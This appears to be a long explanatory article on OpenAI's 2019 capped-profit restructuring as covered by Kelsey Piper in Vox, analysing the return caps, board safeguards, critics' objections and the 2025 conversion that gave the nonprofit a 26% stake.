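# Kelsey Piper's 2019 Vox article on OpenAI's capped-profit restructuring

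## How OpenAI's capped-profit company was designed to work

In April 2019, Vox published an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper about OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that had started as a pure nonprofit and had just announced a company in which outsiders could invest. OpenAI was trying to build machines that could do most paid work, and the company's terms would affect who got the money and who stayed in charge if OpenAI succeeded.

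OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit". Its investors and staff could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in (100 times for the first investors), and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The arrangement lasted, with changes, until October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### A nonprofit in need of capital

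*Profit or Purpose?*, a Chicago Booth podcast episode about OpenAI, explains that a nonprofit has no shareholders and that its board must ensure its assets and work serve the public. A nonprofit may sell things and even run a surplus, but it may not give that surplus to private people. Piper's later Vox article, *Inside OpenAI’s multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company*, notes that a nonprofit can sell its land at a fair price and spend the proceeds on its mission, but that selling it cheaply to the director's nephew would be a crime. Donors to a nonprofit therefore cannot expect a return, and its staff cannot hold shares.

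OpenAI began as a tax-exempt charity, which its founders incorporated in Delaware as OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015. Its stated purpose was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", according to *Counterclaims, Answer, and Defenses* (OpenAI, 2025), a court filing against its co-founder Elon Musk. In *Introducing OpenAI*, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance the technology for everyone's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders reasoned that researchers who owed nobody a profit could focus on the public good.

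OpenAI's goal was what it later called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Its Charter, a statement of principles adopted in 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which criticizes OpenAI's later restructuring, argues that the founders chose a nonprofit because they thought the public would be harmed if a company with a profit motive developed AGI.

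OpenAI also announced in 2015 that Musk, Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and several other backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. Most of that money never arrived. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit-law scholar, told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI had raised $130 million by 2019. In its March 2024 post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI counted less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so it had good reason to make his share look small, but the total is not in much doubt because tax filings show $133 million by 2021. Cloud companies also gave computing credits and discounts.

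By OpenAI's account, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless. Donations fell short of $1 billion but were enough to meet the original target. In the meantime, however, the estimate of what the work would cost had changed.

The main item was compute, the processing power used to train an AI system. OpenAI says it realised this in early 2017, when its staff began calculating how much compute AGI might take and estimated that it would cost billions of dollars a year. Its work on the video game Dota also suggested that more compute would help, since a general learning algorithm kept improving as the team gave it more. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its functional expenses. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that OpenAI saw as its chief rival,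 spent $442 million in total that year. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, December 2024), the company recalled that by 2019 it thought it would need on the order of $10 billion to build AGI. It was arguing for another change of structure when it gave that figure, but it had also written in 2019 that it needed "billions", and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Piper at the time that they had "reached the limits of our fundraising ability as a pure nonprofit".

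People were the other expense. Google and other rich companies were bidding for the same few researchers, and could offer them stock.

The argument for outside capital rests on a premise that OpenAI had written into its Charter, that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence over how AGI affects society. If that is true, $130 million in gifts was unlikely to be enough. The case for needing investors is much weaker if a smaller laboratory could have served the public well enough by, for example, studying safety or advising governments.

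OpenAI's founders had discussed a for-profit arm well before 2019. According to OpenAI's court filing, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation in September 2017. This type of for-profit company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI also says the talks broke down because Musk wanted control. He left the board in February 2018.

### The partnership announced in March 2019

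OpenAI formed the new company, OpenAI LP, on 19 September 2018 and announced it on 11 March 2019. OpenAI (2019) explained in the announcement, *OpenAI LP*, that it had built a hybrid because it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission.

The "LP" in OpenAI LP stands for limited partnership, an old and common legal form. A general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute to it and share in the profits but do not manage it. The nonprofit was the general partner, acting through a small company that it controlled, and the investors and employees were the limited partners. The nonprofit's board, which had no shareholders to answer to, therefore controlled the partnership. Most of the staff, around 100 people, now worked for OpenAI LP, and the nonprofit kept some educational programmes and policy work.

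OpenAI LP's "primary fiduciary obligation", its first legal duty of loyalty, was to advance the aims of the Charter, whereas directors of an ordinary company owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that this duty came before their returns, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI said this could happen if it merged with another organisation that shared its values, which it was willing to do to avoid a competitive race that would make it hard to put safety first.

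This priority came from a contract. Not For Private Gain, a critique that discusses a later version of the company, traces the duty to the company's operating agreement, in which the parties set their own rules. The contract made the duty enforceable, and therefore stronger than a promise in a blog post. But the duty was also less permanent than it may have looked in 2019, because the parties could replace the contract with another.

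OpenAI's paperwork for investors and employees opened with big purple boxes saying that the mission came first. A later version of this notice appears on the front of OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a vehicle through which people invested in OpenAI. It says that the company "may never make a profit", has no obligation to make one, and may put all of its cash flow back into research. Another version, which Piper found on OpenAI's website, advised people to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation". The 2019 box may have differed in detail from these later versions, but they follow the order of priorities OpenAI described in its announcement.

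OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's board members to hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only members without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, which expressly included decisions about paying out money to investors and employees. Limited partners had no fixed date on which to expect a payment, and the people who decided whether to make one were not supposed to receive any of it.

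The board had eight members in March 2019, so a minority could be at most three. Three members were employees: Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. The other five were Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley. OpenAI also listed Hoffman's charitable foundation among its investors. In the announcement, it did not define "financial stake" or explain whether a stake held by a member's foundation counted as the member's own. The rules covered only money that a director stood to make directly from OpenAI LP, not looser ties such as friendship with the founders or business dealings elsewhere.

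### The cap as a formula

Suppose an investor puts in an amount I and agrees a multiple m with OpenAI. Let R be what the investor's stake would have earned with no cap at all. Then:

investor's payout = the smaller of R and m × I

If T is the total that OpenAI LP pays out to everyone over its life, the nonprofit gets the remainder:

nonprofit's payout = T − the sum of all capped payouts

OpenAI called that remainder the excess returns. The same arrangement appears in the 2025 court filing, where holders of capped interests receive returns up to a fixed limit and residual profits go to the nonprofit.

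On the day of the announcement, TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment. With m at 100, the cap is $1 billion. The table shows what happens to the stake at four levels of success.

| Uncapped return on $10 million | Investor receives | Excess to the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
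| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion |

Below the $1 billion cap, the investor is in the same position as a shareholder in any other start-up. Every dollar above it belongs to the nonprofit. OpenAI promised the nonprofit no particular share of profits below the caps, so under the published terms, a company that did very well without exceeding them might have paid the nonprofit little or nothing.

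If the $10 million had bought a right to 1% of all profits (an invented figure, since OpenAI did not publish such terms), the investor would reach the $1 billion limit only after OpenAI LP had paid out $100 billion in total. More generally, ignoring dilution from later funding rounds, a 100x cap takes effect once the company has paid out 100 times what it was worth when the investor bought in, which very few companies ever do.

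OpenAI defended the number by saying it had such an outcome in mind. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. In that case the bottom row of the table applies, and the public gets nearly everything. If OpenAI turned out to be an ordinary success, the top row applies and the cap has no practical effect. How generous the design looks therefore depends a good deal on how likely one thinks AGI was. OpenAI also justified the 100-fold limit as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". In 2019, investors were putting money into a laboratory that had no products and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI.

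The terms OpenAI published did not tie the cap to a time period, so the longer investors waited for their returns, the lower the annual return it allowed. A hundredfold return is about 58% a year over ten years and about 26% a year over twenty.

The figure of 100 applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance, and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds as it made progress and the risk shrank. It gave no figure for employees. An investor with a lower multiple can still receive more, because the cap is the multiple times the amount invested. An investor who puts in $10 million at 100 times can receive at most $1 billion, while one who puts in $100 million at 20 times can receive up to $2 billion. If both reach their limits and the company has paid out $5 billion, the nonprofit receives the remaining $2 billion. Investors in the first round,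 which OpenAI later put at over $100 million, could have received more than $10 billion before reaching their caps.

Outsiders could not calculate the nonprofit's share in advance because they did not know every partner's investment amount and the multiple that capped its return. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI did not disclose the exact terms of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019.

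OpenAI also reserved the right to change the design. It hoped the structure would work until the mission was complete, but added that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". It called its commitment to the mission binding, "legally and personally", but made no such pledge about the cap and named nobody outside OpenAI whose consent it would need to change it. Under charity law, however, the nonprofit could not give private investors its right to the excess returns without getting fair value in exchange, because that right was an asset, much like the piece of land in Piper's example.

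## What Piper's article reported and what it questioned

Piper's article, apparently headlined "Why the world's leading AI charity decided to take billions from investors", came out on 17 April 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced the partnership. She interviewed Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, and Sutskever, its chief scientist. Martin Levine quoted the article at length in Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine about charities, and the account below relies on those quotations. Levine also added criticisms of his own.

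In a blog post on the day of the announcement, founders Brockman and Sutskever presented OpenAI LP as a way to raise more capital for building safe AGI and to distribute its benefits. Brockman was franker with Piper, including about what the new structure still lacked. Piper recalled in 2024 that both men were enthusiastic about the design and saw it as a model for how a company could raise money and still give most of the benefits to humanity.

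### The cap applied to Google

Piper outlined the 100x cap and the nonprofit board's oversight, then illustrated the cap with Jeff Bezos's investment in Google. Bezos reportedly invested $250,000 in 1998. If he had kept the shares, they would have been worth more than $3 billion when Piper wrote. Under OpenAI's cap, he would have received $25 million, and the rest would have gone to humankind.

An investment that turns $250,000 into $3 billion has grown 12,000-fold, 120 times as much as the cap allows. Under the cap, the public would have received $2.975 billion of that, or just over 99%. Piper called the $25 million left for Bezos "a handsome return", which seems fair, since it works out at about 25% a year for 21 years, compared with about 56% without the cap.

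The example shows the cap at its most generous to the public, because Google is one of the best investments ever made and Bezos got in near the start. If his shares had grown only 100-fold, he would have kept everything. People who bought Google shares years later paid far more, and few could have made 100 times their money, so a 100x cap on every shareholder would have given the public much less than 99% of Google as a whole. OpenAI planned lower multiples for later investors, which would have increased the public's share.

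Piper's comparison also treats a share price as if it were a payout. The $3 billion is what buyers would have paid for Bezos's shares because of the profits they expected Google to make, whereas OpenAI's cap applied to money that investors received. Nobody would pay $3 billion for a stake that could never return more than $25 million. The nonprofit would therefore have held a claim on Google's future profits and might have waited decades for the cash. Its board would have decided how to spend the money, so "the public" is shorthand for the nonprofit. The example also assumes that Google would have attracted the same investors and grown just as large if it had capped their returns.

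### Whether 100 times was too high

Other journalists thought the cap was absurdly high. TechCrunch found it understandable that people called the structure "limited" in name only, and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times the investment might have achieved many of the same goals. Vice called the caps "extremely modest" the same week and described OpenAI as now existing partly to enrich venture capitalists.

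How much the size of the cap matters depends on how well the company does. The table shows what share of the returns on a single investment would go to the nonprofit under three different caps.

| Growth of the investment | Cap of 10 | Cap of 20 | Cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 100-fold | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 1,000-fold | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 12,000-fold (Bezos) | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.2% |

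In the Bezos case, the choice of cap hardly matters to the public. TechCrunch's complaint is much stronger for a company that does very well without becoming another Google. If an investment grew 50-fold, which is an excellent return by normal standards, a cap of 10 times the investment would give the nonprofit four-fifths of the returns, while OpenAI's cap would give it nothing.

OpenAI replied that it expected an outcome beyond the table's bottom row. According to the Midas Project, a watchdog group whose analysis Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, Brockman said the caps would return "all but a fraction" of the money to the world. The table supports this for growth in the thousands, but not below 100-fold.

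OpenAI also argued that the first investors were taking a large risk. Suppose an investor expects either to lose everything or to reach the cap. To break even on average, the investor needs a 1% chance of success if the cap is 100 times the investment, 5% if it is 20 times, and 10% if it is 10 times. In 2019 plenty of sensible people would have put OpenAI's chances below 5%, so they would have had no financial reason to invest with a cap of 20 times. This is a decent argument for a high cap, though it leaves out moderate successes, in which investors would also have made money.

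It is hard to know whether OpenAI could have got better terms. The company named two of its first investors, the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's charitable foundation, and called its investors "mission-aligned" and "impact-focused". If that was accurate, some of them might have accepted less than 100 times their money. But Vice wrote that "we've never been able to rely on venture capitalists to better humanity".

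### Brockman's case for a hybrid

Brockman told Piper that a nonprofit is great for having a pure mission, but that "the sad truth is that not enough gets done in a nonprofit". He said of companies that "too much gets done there".

The remark has a serious argument behind it, though it sounds glib. Several rich companies were already working on AI, and they would carry on if OpenAI stayed a charity and ran out of money. One of them might then build AGI with no Charter and no limit on what its shareholders could earn. OpenAI could have raised money by becoming an ordinary company, but its shareholders would have wanted it to sell whatever was profitable, perhaps including things its own researchers thought unsafe. The hybrid was supposed to bring in capital and let OpenAI pay its staff something like stock, while a board with no duty to maximise profits kept the power to refuse investors'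 demands.

Brockman has also said that OpenAI does not have to build AGI itself. Not For Private Gain quotes him describing the true mission as "for AGI to go well for humanity". This fits OpenAI's promise to merge with another organisation if that would avoid a dangerous race. It also makes the need for billions a little less obvious, since a laboratory that does not mind who builds AGI has less reason to keep up with Google. OpenAI's answer, a premise of its Charter, was that it had to be at the cutting edge to have influence.

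### A charity with investors

Some of the criticism was based on the mistaken premise that OpenAI had stopped being a nonprofit. On the day of the announcement, Ruth McCambridge wrote in Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) that OpenAI had decided to "cease being a nonprofit" and had "switched sectors willy-nilly". Levine also described OpenAI as transforming itself into a for-profit organisation. But the nonprofit still existed, controlled the new partnership and ran educational programmes, as McCambridge reported later in the same article.

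McCambridge's criticism of the directors was stronger. OpenAI allowed a minority of them to hold stakes in the partnership, which she jokingly suggested calling "partial inurement", after the tax law term for a charity's money ending up with its insiders. American law forbids inurement, but the joke didn't show that OpenAI had broken the law, because a charity may own a company and the company may pay people. Still, she had identified a conflict of interest that OpenAI itself took seriously enough to bar directors with a stake from voting on payouts. TechCrunch wrote that control of the money was "theoretically" with people who had no incentive to take it.

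TechCrunch worried more broadly that OpenAI would now make decisions with financial returns in mind, which its founders had promised in 2015 to avoid. It asked how this made OpenAI different from the huge companies it had set itself against. OpenAI could point to the agreements in which every investor and employee accepted that the Charter came first. It also said that it would concentrate on research for the time being rather than commercial products. When Microsoft invested that July, Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license its technology, and would not do so if that conflicted with its mission.

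These replies deal with formal decisions, such as whether to approve a payout or sign a licence. They do less to address the financial pressure on a hundred employees who stood to become rich if the company grew. Those employees chose every day what to work on and how carefully to test it, and the voting rule did not apply to them. Piper took this problem seriously in her 2024 article, where she blamed OpenAI's later troubles mainly on "understandable failures of foresight". She thought the founders had misjudged how much power corporate governance rules would have once employees had millions of dollars at stake and investors had billions.

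### Less openness, and nobody outside to check

OpenAI had also changed its mind about sharing its work. Nonprofit Quarterly had reported in 2016 that OpenAI would make everything it learned freely available, as a counterweight to Google, Microsoft and Facebook. In 2019 Brockman told Piper that giving everybody access to very capable AI systems "isn't actually guaranteed to have a good outcome". Two months before the interview appeared, OpenAI had withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that could continue any text in plausible prose, because it feared people would use it to produce spam and propaganda.

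Brockman argued that nobody can recall a model once copies are on the internet, so a lab that is unsure whether a release would be dangerous has good reason to wait. That part of his argument is hard to dispute, even for someone who thinks OpenAI was too nervous about GPT-2.

Brockman called this a "shift", something OpenAI had come to realise, but Sutskever had held much the same view almost from the beginning. Within weeks of OpenAI's launch, he argued in an email, which the programmer Simon Willison later reproduced on his blog, that it would make sense to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". In the meantime he favoured sharing everything because it helped with recruitment. Researchers recruited on that basis had some reason to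 feel misled when the email came out.

Levine objected more to the concentration of power than to the risk of misuse. He argued that if OpenAI kept its technology to itself, responsibility for making sure it served the common good would fall on the board "and not on the community". Outsiders could check OpenAI's published research and build competing systems, but without publication they had to trust eight directors they had not chosen. Brockman's point about dangerous releases does not really answer this, because a laboratory can keep a model off the internet and still let outsiders inspect it or give them a say in how to use it.

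Brockman conceded much of this. He told Piper that "representative governance" was a gap in the current structure, that AGI should not be "just a Silicon Valley thing", and that OpenAI wanted broad input on how to get the right people represented. His quoted answers include no plan or date. Four years later, he told an audience in San Francisco that "we're starting to think about democratic decision-making", according to The Business Standard's *OpenAI is exploring collective decisions on AI, like Wikipedia entries*.

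Levine found the admission damning. He argued that OpenAI had taken a leap with no structure to protect its principles, and that it should give up its nonprofit status because nothing assured that its work would serve the public good "as the public defines it". This goes too far, because American charities do not generally need the public to approve their programmes. A board decides how to pursue the mission, and regulators and courts can intervene if it lets private people benefit from the charity's assets. By that standard OpenAI was as accountable as most charities, and giving up its status would not have added any outside oversight.

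OpenAI's board, unlike those of most charities, might have to decide whether to release a system that can do most people's jobs. A state attorney general can work out whether a charity sold its land too cheaply, but is much less able to judge a decision like that. Brockman himself described AGI as "world-altering technology", and the ordinary level of charity oversight seems inadequate for it.

### Whether OpenAI believed its own argument

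Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, wrote a blog post about the change on 12 March 2019 but did not share it widely at the time because so many people were yelling. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan (2020) argued that OpenAI's decision followed from a belief that AGI might arrive soon, through a lot of computing power and a few new insights. Anyone who believes this will think OpenAI needs much more money and investors need a reason to provide it. On this view, the cap and the nonprofit board are attempts to preserve the original mission despite the investors.

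Irpan did not share the belief strongly, if at all. In 2019 he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045, and he moved the date up to 2035 before publishing the post. He therefore had little stake in defending OpenAI's premise when he judged that its conclusion followed from it.

Irpan also thought that the two sides were arguing about the wrong thing. OpenAI's defenders kept explaining why AGI would need so much capital. Irpan believed that the critics already understood this, but thought OpenAI did not believe its own claims and was using AGI as a front to stay solvent. The Vice article, for example, cited experts who considered AGI a myth, criticized start-ups for using the term "AI" to create hype, and suggested that the hype would serve OpenAI's financial interests. Irpan had some sympathy with the distrust, since many technology companies had misled investors with grand claims and outsiders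 had no obligation to take OpenAI at its word.

The views of OpenAI's own staff could not settle the matter. Jack Clark, its policy director, told TechCrunch that OpenAI had been discussing the change with everyone involved for more than a year, and Irpan saw current and former employees cautiously supporting it on Twitter. But Irpan pointed out that people who think AGI is near are more likely to join OpenAI, and that the employees who speak publicly are not a random sample. By 2024, Piper had been interviewing OpenAI's leaders and staff for six years, and she came away convinced that the founders had been sincere. That is better evidence, but sincere founders can still design a structure that fails under pressure.

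Irpan was fairly relaxed about the outcome. If AGI came soon, he thought it would be good for OpenAI to have the money. If it did not, some venture capitalists would lose their investment and the world would get some interesting research. He did not consider that OpenAI might make a fortune from products well short of AGI, in which case a cap of 100 times could leave the public with little or nothing. He did relay critics' question about what would stop OpenAI from later raising the cap to 1,000 times. OpenAI had not promised to keep the cap unchanged.

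## Whether the cap kept most of the money for the public

OpenAI was still losing money when it abolished the caps in October 2025, so the nonprofit never collected any excess returns. It gave up its claim on any future excess returns in exchange for shares. Whether that was a good trade for the public depends on how high the caps would have been by the time OpenAI made large profits, and on how large those profits turn out to be.

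### Lower caps for later investors

OpenAI had said that later investors would get lower multiples, and they did. In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently meaning the cap on new investments, not the original ones.

Microsoft's cap matters most because its $1 billion made up 85% of the limited partners' contributions. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that OpenAI declined to disclose Microsoft's cap. Some accounts say it was 100x, the same as the first investors' cap. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, described documents that allowed Microsoft a profit of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, or about seven times its money. A 100x cap on the first $1 billion alone would have come to $100 billion, so Microsoft cannot have had one by 2023,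 though the multiple it agreed to in 2019 may have been different.

The same figure came up in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's lawyer asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a $92 billion return. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Nadella confirmed the number but said the return could just as easily have been zero. The projection equals the cap, so the memo described a case in which OpenAI earned enough for the cap to limit Microsoft's return.

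The 2023 documents also set out who would be paid first. Once the first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it reached its $92 billion limit. Other investors and employees would take another 49% until they had made about $150 billion. Until Microsoft reached its limit, the nonprofit could expect about 2%. Each share would pass to the nonprofit once its holders reached their limit. OpenAI would have had to make roughly $200 billion in profit before the nonprofit took over Microsoft's share, and roughly $320 billion before the nonprofit received all further profit.

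### A cap that rose every year

In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change under which the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. A footnote in the memo shown at the trial gave the same annual increase, which GeekWire noted could roughly double Microsoft's return within four years. Critics had asked in 2019 what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap to 1,000 times an investment. If the rule applied to the first investors, their cap would have passed that level in 2037 without any further decision.

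A fixed multiple is worth less the longer investors have to wait, so there was a reasonable case for some increase, but 20% a year is a lot. Any company that keeps making money will eventually reach a fixed cap, but it will reach a cap that grows this fast only if investors' returns grow even faster. Delay would also have cost the nonprofit a great deal, because ten annual increases multiply a cap by about 6.2, which would raise Microsoft's limit from $92 billion to about $570 billion.

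### Whether 100 times was ever going to bind

In a July 2019 email, which GeekWire found among the court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make its real money by selling OpenAI cloud computing, and the cap did not limit that revenue.

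OpenAI then grew much faster than most people expected. Investors valued it at $300 billion in 2025. In June 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race* reported a valuation of $852 billion from a funding round in March. In November, Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) put it at $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's starting valuation is harder to establish. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft had a significant stake but not a majority. If Microsoft's $1 billion bought less than half of the company, OpenAI was worth more than $2 billion. If, for illustration, it was worth $3 billion when the first investors bought in, its value had grown 100-fold by the time it reached $300 billion.

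Dilution would have made the investors' stakes grow by less. When a company raises money by issuing new shares, each existing holder owns a smaller percentage of it. For example, OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at 32.5% before the recent funding rounds and roughly 27% after them, so Microsoft's percentage fell by about a sixth even though it sold nothing. The table shows the multiple a first-round investor would have made on their money, assuming the $3 billion starting value.

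| OpenAI's valuation | No dilution | Percentage halved | Percentage cut to a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion (2025) | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | 284 | 142 | 95 |
| $1.25 trillion (November 2026) | 417 | 208 | 139 |

So even the 100x cap, which looked absurdly high to many people in 2019, was within reach seven years later. The 20% rule would have raised the cap to 144x by 2026, so the return in the heavily diluted case would be close to the cap. As in the Bezos example, these returns are based on share prices, not payouts.

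Microsoft's much lower cap was already a serious constraint. Under the old terms, Microsoft could have received at most its $13 billion back plus $92 billion in profit, or about $123 billion in total after one annual 20% increase in the profit limit. After the switch to ordinary shares, OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion. However, Microsoft now gets 27% of whatever OpenAI pays out, instead of 49% until it reached the limit. Ignoring the annual increases, it does better than under the old terms if OpenAI pays out more than about $390 billion over its life.

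### What the nonprofit owned and what it got

While OpenAI was negotiating the conversion in 2024, Piper wrote another article for Vox about what the nonprofit had to sell. The nonprofit owned much of OpenAI's intellectual property, controlled the company, and had a right to all returns above the caps. Control alone often adds about 40% to the price of shares. Piper collected estimates of what the company owed the nonprofit for all three, ranging from $37 billion to $80 billion.

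The low figure matched a press report that the nonprofit would receive at least 25% of the company. Some experts suspected that the figure covered only easily measured assets, such as intellectual property and business agreements. Mowshowitz thought a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with most of the shares, because most of OpenAI's value lay in the small chance of an enormous success, and the nonprofit owned nearly all of that value.

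Piper was not ready to accept Musk's accusation that OpenAI was robbing a charity. She pointed to Mastercard, whose conversion from a nonprofit left behind a foundation now worth $47 billion. But she wrote that people could fairly call the whole thing a bait and switch if the nonprofit ended up "shooed away with a quarter of the company" when careful estimates gave it most of the value.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with a 26% stake, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. That was far more than the figures in Piper's article, but the percentage had barely moved, and almost all of the increase came from the company's higher valuation. On money alone, the deal comes very close to failing Piper's test. It did better on control than she expected, because the foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Piper had also thought that a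 very rich foundation might do the public more good than a board whose power existed only on paper.

The Foundation also got a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. It pays off only if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year, and the number of extra shares depends on how far the price exceeds that mark. OpenAI describes the extra equity as "significant" but gives no amount. Mowshowitz doubts the company will honour the warrant.

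The New York Times obtained the Foundation's first tax filing since the deal. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a passage reporting that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, presumably through the warrant. The Foundation had started the year with about $14 million, and these holdings made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

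The Foundation's stake is probably worth much more now. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, but OpenAI has issued new shares since the deal, so the Foundation's percentage has probably fallen. If it fell by as much as Microsoft's did in the earlier rounds, it would be about 21.6%, worth $270 billion. Nearly all of this wealth is on paper. In 2025 the Foundation gave away about $41 million.

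### When the old design would have paid more

Let C be the total that investors and staff could claim under their caps, and V the total that OpenAI pays out over its life. The old design gave the nonprofit V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. A 26% stake gives it 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74.

As an illustration, suppose that C is $500 billion. The break-even point is then about $676 billion.

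| Total payout (V) | Nonprofit under the old design | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The actual value of C is not public, and plausible estimates vary widely. The limits in the 2023 documents add up to $242 billion. The financial columnist Matt Levine, whom Mowshowitz cites, estimated about $272 billion, which would put the break-even point at $368 billion. But if the 20% rule had applied to everyone for ten years, the $242 billion would have grown to about $1.5 trillion, and OpenAI would have had to pay out $2 trillion before the old design did better.

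Investors in OpenAI's 2024 funding round would have no cap on their profits, according to a press report that the blog mjtsai quotes in *OpenAI to Become For-Profit Company*. They would have taken a share of even the largest profits, so V − C overstates what the nonprofit would have received.

The old design would give the nonprofit more than a 26% stake would only if the payout were very large, as in the bottom row of the table. Suppose C is $500 billion and the payout will be either $500 billion or $5 trillion. At the smaller payout, the nonprofit gets nothing under the old design and $130 billion with a 26% stake. The old design is still worth more on average if the chance of the larger payout is above about 4%. A charity might reasonably prefer the safer option, since it can do a great deal with $130 billion and may not need $4.5 trillion. But OpenAI had justified its whole structure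 by the possibility of an extreme outcome, so it would be odd for it to treat that possibility as remote when valuing the nonprofit's claim.

The warrant closes some of the gap, but surely not all of it. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the warrant would have to bring the Foundation another $3.2 trillion, or 64% of the total, to match the old design.

### The argument over ordinary shares

Altman defended the change in a May 2025 letter, writing that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many great AGI companies. The reasoning is that competition should make extreme profits less likely for any one company, and so make a claim on them less valuable. Ordinary shares also pay the charity if OpenAI is very successful without making extreme profits. Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, made this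 point when the deal closed, saying that the more the company succeeds, "the more the nonprofit's equity stake will be worth" (Nolan, 2025).

The journalist Garrison Lovely saw a contradiction in Altman's argument, because if OpenAI no longer expected trillions in profit, the caps should hardly have mattered and investors would have had little reason to want them removed. This is mostly right, but Microsoft would have reached its cap long before OpenAI had made a trillion dollars. The caps could therefore still have been worth a lot to the nonprofit even if Altman was right about competition.

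Lovely also valued OpenAI in an extreme case, using the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to the world. He got $30.9 trillion, of which Microsoft would have received less than 1% under its cap. Mowshowitz agrees with Lovely about the deal but calls this calculation "deeply silly". He still argues that most of the money OpenAI might make is in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion, and that the nonprofit gave private investors at least $250 billion, which he calls theft. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had to protect the charity's assets, let the deal go ahead.

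The latest valuation favours the critics. Investors who value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion expect it to eventually pay out more than that, on average, because they discount future payments. At a total payout of $1.25 trillion, the 26% stake beats the old design only if C is above $925 billion. C could have reached that level under the 20% rule, but only after many years of increases.

OpenAI had a more practical reason to give up the caps. In December 2024 it wrote that ordinary shares would let it raise the capital it needed on "conventional terms". Axios reported in *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) that by the following May, tens of billions of dollars in recent funding depended on a restructuring, and that the investors, led by the Japanese technology group SoftBank, wanted it finished by the end of the year.

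Mowshowitz replies that this explains uncapped shares for new investors but not the removal of caps that earlier investors had accepted. He also doubts that anyone would have demanded a refund after their stake had more than doubled in value.

Microsoft's position helps explain why OpenAI also dropped the old caps. Under the 2019 agreement, major decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed most of the money, which in practice meant Microsoft. A Microsoft executive testified that this requirement covered the conversion, according to GeekWire. OpenAI had to convert to get SoftBank's money, and it needed Microsoft's approval to do so. Microsoft had little reason to agree unless it benefited from the change.

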